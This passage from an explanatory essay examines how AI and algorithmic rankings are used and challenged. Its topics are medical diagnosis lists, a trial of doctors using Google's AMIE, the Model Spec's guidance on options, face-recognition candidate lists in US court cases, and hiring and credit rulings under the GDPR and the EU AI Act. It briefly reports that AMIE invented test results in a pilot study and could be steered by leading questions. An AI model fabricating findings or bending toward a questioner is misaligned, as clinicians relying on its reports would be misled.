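With this training, the model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one diagnosis and a confidence level. But the first diagnosis was correct only 43 per cent of the time, down from 55 per cent. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the diagnoses, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to put its best one first. A doctor therefore has to read past the first diagnosis to benefit from the new training. In programming tasks, the first answer also improved a great deal, so this trade-off doesn't always occur.

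Some models generate alternatives that the reader may never see. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains a model to write several solutions to a problem and then merge them into one. The reward for the set encourages variety, and the reward for the merged solution depends on whether it is correct. This may give better answers, but a reader who receives only the merged solution can't compare it with the solutions it came from.

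### Does the list widen a doctor's thinking or replace it?

McDuff and colleagues published the final version of their trial in *Nature* in 2025. Twenty US doctors worked on 302 difficult published cases, with two doctors of similar experience assigned to each case. Each doctor first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and medical references, and the other revised theirs using AMIE, which answered questions in a chat. Specialists who knew the full case judged the lists without being told who or what had written them.

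| Who wrote the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors after using search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Doctors who used AMIE added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. Doctors who used search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. The AMIE group had done worse without help and so had more room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference. Based on the published percentages, AMIE users recovered about 35 per cent of the diagnoses they had missed, while search users recovered about 19 per cent.

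AMIE mainly lengthened the doctors' lists, from typically six diagnoses to eight, compared with seven after search. It hardly improved their first choice compared with search. A longer list is more likely to include the right disease, so some of the gain may come from length alone. However, the specialists rated the lists written with AMIE as more appropriate, which suggests that at least some of the extra diagnoses were reasonable. Revising a list took about seven minutes with either AMIE or search.

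The doctors had the right diagnosis in their top ten 52 per cent of the time, but would have had it 59 per cent of the time if they had copied AMIE's list. In interviews, they said they discarded suggestions they thought were wrong, and they tended to keep their own first ideas. They were therefore still using their own judgement, but it led them to leave out some correct diagnoses that AMIE had listed.

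The trial protected that judgement by having every doctor write a list before seeing AMIE's. In a busy clinic, a doctor might ask the model first and never form her own opinion, and the trial doesn't show how well she would do. Its cases were also puzzles with enough clues to reach the answer, unlike the case of a patient who has just arrived with a cough.

Chatting with AMIE carried risks that a fixed list doesn't. Several doctors noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions the evidence didn't support. In a pilot study, AMIE could invent test results when asked about ones missing from the case, so McDuff and colleagues warned the doctors not to ask for such results.

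AMIE is based on PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared newer models with physicians on hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek's lists of possible diseases averaged a nearly perfect 4.98. Physicians were still significantly better at stating the current diagnosis, and GPT-5.1 tended to list the right disease without naming it as the main diagnosis. The comparison covers what the models wrote, and a doctor working with a model might do better or worse than either alone.

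### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Most such systems give a recommendation and then explain it, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes as "recommend and defend". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposes that systems instead help people test their own hypotheses. A doctor who suspects ringworm could see the evidence for and against it, do the same for eczema, and then decide for herself.

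One way to calculate such evidence is called weight of evidence:

weight = log₁₀(share of patients with the disease who have the sign ÷ share of other patients who have it)

Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with ringworm and 10 per cent of other patients have a ring-shaped rash. The weight of that sign is log₁₀ 6, or about +0.78. Suppose also that the rash is the same on both arms, as it is in 10 per cent of ringworm patients and 40 per cent of others. The weight of that sign is about −0.60. If the two signs are independent, their weights add up to +0.18, which makes ringworm about 1.5 times as likely relative to the alternatives as it was before. A list with "ringworm" at rank 1 would not show that one of the two signs counts strongly against it.

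Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in experiments with people in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants who saw the evidence decided more accurately and relied less on the system than those who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to rely on the system too little. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the same idea to pictures of possible skin cancers.

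The main drawback of this approach is the effort it takes. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and suggests the approach for important decisions that experts have time to consider. A doctor who spent 30 seconds on the evidence for each of ten diseases would need five minutes per patient. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work better when people have to make decisions at scale.

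A language model asked for arguments on both sides can write plausible ones for almost any disease, whereas Le and colleagues calculated their evidence with a statistical method. A doctor would have to check that the signs the model mentions are in the patient's notes and that they favour the disease. This is still easier than checking a bare percentage, because she can look up a sign.

### Options or a plain answer?

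OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has no general rule for or against lists. It tells models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks for colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and say so. If she asks for the Giants' roster, it should ask which of three teams she means, unless it already knows which one she supports. In the examples where a user asks for a podcast name or a tweet, the model offers three suggestions.

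Under the *Model Spec*, a model should present the strongest case for each side of a disputed matter, such as whether to tax the wealthy more, and give each side attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. A numbered list suits this poorly because it gives a fringe view and a majority view one line each. Where no valid opposing view exists, the model should answer plainly. For example, it should answer "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" with yes, because a second option would suggest a dispute that doesn't exist.

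OpenAI also ranks the possible results of a factual question. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong one. The document doesn't specify how far apart these results are, but the gaps determine how likely an answer must be to be right before a model should give it confidently. Suppose the values are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If p is the chance of being right, a confident answer is worth 4p − 2 on average and a hedged one 2p − 1, so the confident answer is better when p is above 50 per cent. If a confident mistake is worth −4 instead of −2, as it might be in medicine, the confident answer is better only when p is above 75 per cent.

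The same document tells models to express doubt in everyday language and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This is sensible because the percentages are often poor, but users may then be unable to tell a close second from a remote possibility. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

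Options are most useful to a reader who can choose between them. A sports fan who asks about the Giants knows which team she means, and a podcaster knows which name he likes. A doctor can order a test that separates two diseases. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash often can't tell which disease is more likely, and may pick the one that frightens her least or most. Advice on what to do next would help her more, and it should name the serious possibilities so that she understands why it matters.

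In another of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user sends a blurred photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name, rather than guess ibuprofen or refuse. A ranked list of five likely medicines would look more helpful, but the user still couldn't tell which pill was in the bottle.

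## Can a person affected by a ranking challenge it?

Operators, doctors and shoppers can look at a ranked list and disagree with it, but the people it includes or leaves out usually never see it. Before they can challenge the result, they have to learn that a search took place and get enough of the records to find a mistake.

### What a challenger needs

Clare Garvie, who studies police face searches, wrote *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) for the magazine of the NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. She divides a search into five steps: choosing the probe image, choosing the database, editing the image, running the algorithm and reviewing the candidates. A defendant needs records of all five, because each can introduce different errors.

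The original probe image shows how much of the face was visible, and the edited copies show what police changed. Garvie describes investigations in which officers pasted another person's eyes over a suspect's closed ones, replaced an open mouth and chin with a picture from the internet, or merged blurred photos of two people. The New York Police Department has also searched with photos of celebrities it thought looked like the suspect. The software can't distinguish the suspect's own features from the substitutes, so a match may depend on another person's features.

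Details of the database can show whether the culprit could have been on the list. If police searched only people arrested in one county, they could not have found a culprit who had never been arrested there.

The search settings show how selective the search was. In a brief that Justice Fasciale (2026) summarises in the New Jersey ruling *State v. Tybear Miles*, the biometrics expert Michael King explained that police may set a low threshold so that the list is always full, however poor the matches.

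The full list, with its scores, shows how close the alternatives were. Suppose the police file records only that Baker matched with a score of 0.85, but the list shows Evans just behind him at 0.81. Baker's lawyer could ask an expert to repeat the search with another frame from the same footage, which might put Evans first. The lawyer could also ask where Evans was that day. If the runner-up had been Adams at 0.62, the list would have been of little use to Baker's defence.

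A rank can be just as informative as a score. In an affidavit published by the NACDL, Garvie says that police in one case charged a person who had appeared at rank 319. The software had scored 318 other images as more similar to the probe. The right person can rank low when a photo is poor, so this doesn't prove innocence, but the reviewer should explain why they passed over the others.

Reviewers often don't record why they chose a candidate. Garvie found that most places don't require them to take notes on how they reached a conclusion. Notes made at the time could show that an officer chose a face after reading the person's criminal record. If the officer first explains the choice in court, they may honestly remember it differently.

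Disclosure harms the other people on the list, nearly all of whom are innocent. Their police photos go to a stranger's lawyer, who has a reason to suggest that one of these people committed the crime. A judge can limit this harm by restricting who sees the photos and what they may do with them.

### Lynch: the photographs nobody could compare

In September 2015 two undercover detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself Midnight. One detective photographed him with an old phone while pretending to take a call, so the pictures were partly blurred and showed him from an angle. A crime analyst then compared one picture with the county's booking photos.

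The *Amici Curiae Brief* (2019) by the ACLU, ACLU of Florida, EFF, Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology and Innocence Project, which supported the defendant, uses the court record to describe the search result. The software returned several candidates, none with more than "one star" of confidence, and the analyst didn't know how many stars were possible. The analyst also said the best match is sometimes further down the list. But the detectives received only the top-ranked photo, which showed Willie Lynch, and his criminal history.

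Lynch argued that police had the wrong man. His lawyers learned of the search eight days before the final pretrial hearing, and the state never gave them the photos of the other candidates (four, according to Criminal Legal News). At trial the detectives identified Lynch as the seller, the jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

On appeal, Lynch relied on *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court ruling that obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the defendant. After a conviction, evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that the trial would have ended differently if the defence had had it. The Florida appeal court decided in 2018 that Lynch had not met this test because he couldn't show that the other candidates resembled him. Goldberg (2021), in *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?*, objects that he couldn't show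 it because the state had refused to let him see the photos.

The court also asked whether the other candidates looked like Lynch, when it mattered more whether any of them looked like the man in the detective's picture.

The court also had other reasons. The jurors had compared the detective's pictures with Lynch himself, and Biometric Update's *Florida legislators schooled in biometrics as appeal court rejects other matches* reports that the judges cited his first lawyer's reluctance to call the analyst as a witness. That reluctance is a fair point against Lynch. The jurors' comparison is weaker support for the verdict, because the software had selected Lynch for his likeness to those pictures and the jurors never saw who else it had selected. Florida's Supreme Court declined to hear the case for lack of jurisdiction.

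### Arteaga: the rest of the record

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hitting an employee with a handgun and escaping with $8,950. A state intelligence centre ran a face search, found no matches and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent all their footage to the New York Police Department. An officer there chose a different still, searched again and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager then each picked Arteaga's photo from a line-up that included photos of five people who weren't suspects.

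Before the trial, Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items about the search. Prosecutors supplied two of them, including the first ten candidates for each still, in order and with scores. Arteaga thus received, without a court order, the kind of list that Lynch had tried and failed to get. The remaining 11 items included the name of the software, its source code and error rates, the edited probe images, details of the database and the analyst's qualifications.

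Many of the results contained two separate sets of candidates for one probe image. This suggested that police had used two databases or two programs, which gave the defence a reason to ask for more information.

The trial judge refused the request. She reasoned that the search had produced "nothing more than a photograph that resembles" the still, and that police had arrested Arteaga because two witnesses identified him. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), overruled her and ordered prosecutors to provide all 11 items. The judges reasoned that if the search had picked the wrong man, the witnesses had been choosing from a line-up that didn't include the culprit. The records might also lead to another suspect or show that the investigation had been careless.

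Prosecutors had called it "purely speculative" that the records would help Arteaga. The judges answered that nobody could know whether the records would help without seeing them. Lynch had needed the same answer in Florida. The judges considered the procedure flawed but did not exclude the witnesses' identifications from the trial.

The two outcomes differ partly because of timing. Lynch had to show that the photos could have changed a verdict. Arteaga was still awaiting trial in a state with broad disclosure rules, so he only had to show that the records were relevant. A defendant who learns of a search only after conviction therefore faces a much harder test to obtain the same list.

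### What New Jersey requires now

New Jersey's Supreme Court limited the Arteaga ruling in June 2026, in the case of Tybear Miles, who is charged with a 2021 murder in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in street footage as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. An officer searched with the account's profile picture and reported a "positive match" for Miles.

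Prosecutors later disclosed two lists of ten candidates. Pictures of Miles filled the first five places on one list, but he was eighth on the other, behind candidates whom the software scored as more similar. A lawyer who received only one of the lists would think the match was strong or weak depending on which one it was. It is also unclear where the lists came from, since the New Jersey State Police found no record of a search for this case.

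The trial judge had ordered prosecutors to produce the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case. Fasciale, writing for a unanimous court, rejected any fixed checklist. Prosecutors must identify the software, the database and the operator, and must show how police used the software and database, including the probe image and any edits. He added that in most cases a fair trial will require at least this information.

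They do not yet have to hand over the source code or other trade secrets. If the state shows good reason to protect such material, the defendant has to show a "particularized need" for it. Miles's lawyer had told the judges that he didn't know how helpful the code would be. Not having it may matter less than it seems, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, and the code alone would hardly explain why one face outscored another. An expert would probably learn more by running the software on other frames.

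Some states require disclosure by law. Washington requires agencies to tell defendants before trial that face recognition was used on them, and to keep records that allow audits. Maryland's 2024 law also requires the state to name the systems and databases used and to disclose the results that led to further investigation. A prosecutor could read that last requirement as excluding candidates whom nobody investigated, the people Lynch was asking about.

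### "It was only a lead"

Prosecutors often reply that the defence has no need to examine the search because they do not offer it as evidence. In Miles's case, the State of New Jersey argued in its *Appellant's Brief in Support of Motion* that the informant would have led police to the same relatives and acquaintances without any search. The state's police chiefs said in a brief that the technology had "played only a minimal role" (NJSACOP, 2025).

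The strength of this reply depends on the identifications made after the search. Miles's sister and his former girlfriend recognised him in shop footage from before the shooting. They know his face well, so they are much less likely than a stranger to confuse him with a lookalike. The witnesses against Arteaga were strangers who had seen the robber briefly, and the search had supplied the photo they picked. Excluding the search from the trial would not undo its influence on those witnesses.

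Fasciale did not accept the reply, even with better witnesses. Nobody had identified Miles as the gunman, several other men were near the victim, and Miles disputes that police would have questioned the same people without the search. The state's attorney general supported the prosecution on trade secrets but agreed that it is prudent to disclose which image police searched with and which matches they found.

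A search treated only as a lead is also easy to leave out of the case file. Garvie notes that warrant applications often don't mention the search, or name only the company or the database. She suggests that defence lawyers could request information about any search whenever identity is disputed and police have a picture of the suspect. The system used in Lynch's case, run by the Pinellas County sheriff, handles about 8,000 searches a month. According to Goldberg, the county's public defender reported never receiving any information about these searches from prosecutors.

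The full list may not even reach the investigator. After a specialist's review, the FBI's internal search unit sends its agents no more than two photos, so an agent who hands over his entire file would still leave out most of the candidates.

### Are the records there?

A court can order disclosure only of records that still exist. Garvie found that few if any US agencies had rules on how long to keep search results and reviewers' notes. If prosecutors can't comply with an order, they may drop the case or offer a favourable plea deal, but neither establishes whether the match was right.

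In Britain, police forces have to audit 1 per cent of their records of searches on the Police National Database. LBC gives the figures that the inspectorate, HMICFRS, cited in 2026:

| State of the audit | Police forces in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Audited more than the required share | 10 |
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
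| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 regional forces demonstrably did the required checks. Some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have done them too, but nobody outside those forces could tell.

The inspectors also found that the searchable database still held custody images that police should have deleted. A person shown in one of these images has good grounds to complain if a search returns it, but is unlikely to learn that it did.

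The data protection regulator, the ICO, published audits of five police forces in August 2026. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO made 107 recommendations, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO wants clearer records of which personal information police use, where it comes from and whom they share it with. It also wants forces to make sure that images for these searches come from appropriate sources. Any log should include these basic details, because without them a suspect's lawyer could not reconstruct the search even if the police cooperated fully.

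### Ranked too low to be seen

A high rank brought Lynch to the attention of the police, but a job applicant is harmed by a low rank, because she never reaches a recruiter. She can't tell from the rejection letter whether anyone read her application.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

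In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue. US discrimination law covers employers and their agents. She held that Workday could count as an agent if its software recommends some applicants and rejects others, as Mobley claims. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet would not be making such choices for the employer.

In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Two months later she extended the collective action to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates.

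A collective action matters because one applicant can't see a pattern. Suppose software advances 20 per cent of applicants under 40 and 12 per cent of equally qualified older ones. A rejected 50-year-old knows only her own result, which a fair system could also have produced. The difference appears only in the records of thousands of applicants, which the company holds.

Even those records may not settle who is responsible. The employer made the decisions if recruiters chose freely from the whole ranked list, but if they never looked past the first page, the software in effect rejected every candidate ranked below it.

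### When the ranking is the decision

The EU's highest court has dealt with a similar question about credit scores. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person also has the right to demand human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

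SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the chance that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company gave her the score and a general description of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend.

The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled differently, neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and the bank could have said that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

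The ruling did not concern job applicants, but its reasoning fits many rankings. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, has software rank them and reads only the first 50. A recruiter chooses among those 50, but no person makes any choice about the other 950. The same ranking can therefore be an aid to a human decision about some applicants and an automated decision about the rest.

A ranking reflects a judgement about each applicant, and if that judgement is biased, recruiters who stop partway down the list will keep leaving out the same people. The employer might object that recruiters stopped partway through long piles of applications before there was any software, but if the pile was in order of arrival, who got left out depended on when they applied rather than on a judgement about them.

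A recruiter's formal choice may also change nothing for the first 50 candidates. If she always invites the first ten, her approval doesn't affect the result. One practical test would be how often she departs from the order. An employer has a better claim that its recruiters decide if it can show that they regularly invite people from rank 40 and reject people from rank 3. However, recruiters who follow a good ranking might do so because they agree with it.

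### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025 the same court ruled on how much a person is entitled to know. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by the GDPR.

The court held that the company must explain, in a form she can understand, how it actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her how much different data would have changed the outcome, for example that she would have passed with two fewer late payments.

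A company can no longer withhold an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal trade secrets. It must show the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. New Jersey's judges now use a similar method for source code.

An explanation of a person's score still may not explain their rank. Suppose an employer always interviews the top 20, and an applicant scores higher than 90 per cent of the others. With the same data and score, she would rank about tenth among 100 applicants and get an interview, but about hundredth among 1,000 and not get one. A useful answer would include the lowest score that led to an interview and what would have raised hers above it. To provide this, the employer would have to keep all the applicants' scores, but wouldn't have to reveal their names.

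Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't solely automated, such as when a recruiter makes the final choice. If an organization bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision seriously affects a person, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers many high-risk systems, including those used for hiring.

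### Two people for each identification

Article 14 of the AI Act also has a rule for systems that identify people from a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They can work for the same organization, and one of them can be the person who ran the search.

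EU or national lawmakers can drop the requirement for two checks in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong identification can lead to arrest or deportation. A shortage of trained reviewers on a small night shift would justify an exception for urgent cases better than one for every search.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it and the other duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

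Much will depend on how organizations interpret "separately". If the second reviewer receives only the face the first reviewer chose, she knows his conclusion, and it may sway her as suggested matches swayed people in the experiments. She would be more independent if she received the whole candidate list in a different order, without his choice, and a match were accepted only if both picked the same person. The Act doesn't specify which of these procedures to use.

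Article 12 requires the logs of such a system to record at least when somebody used it, which database it searched, the input image for any search that led to a match, and who verified the result. With these logs, a lawyer in a case like Arteaga's would know the database, the input image and whom to question. The logs need not include the other candidates, their scores or the reviewers' reasons.
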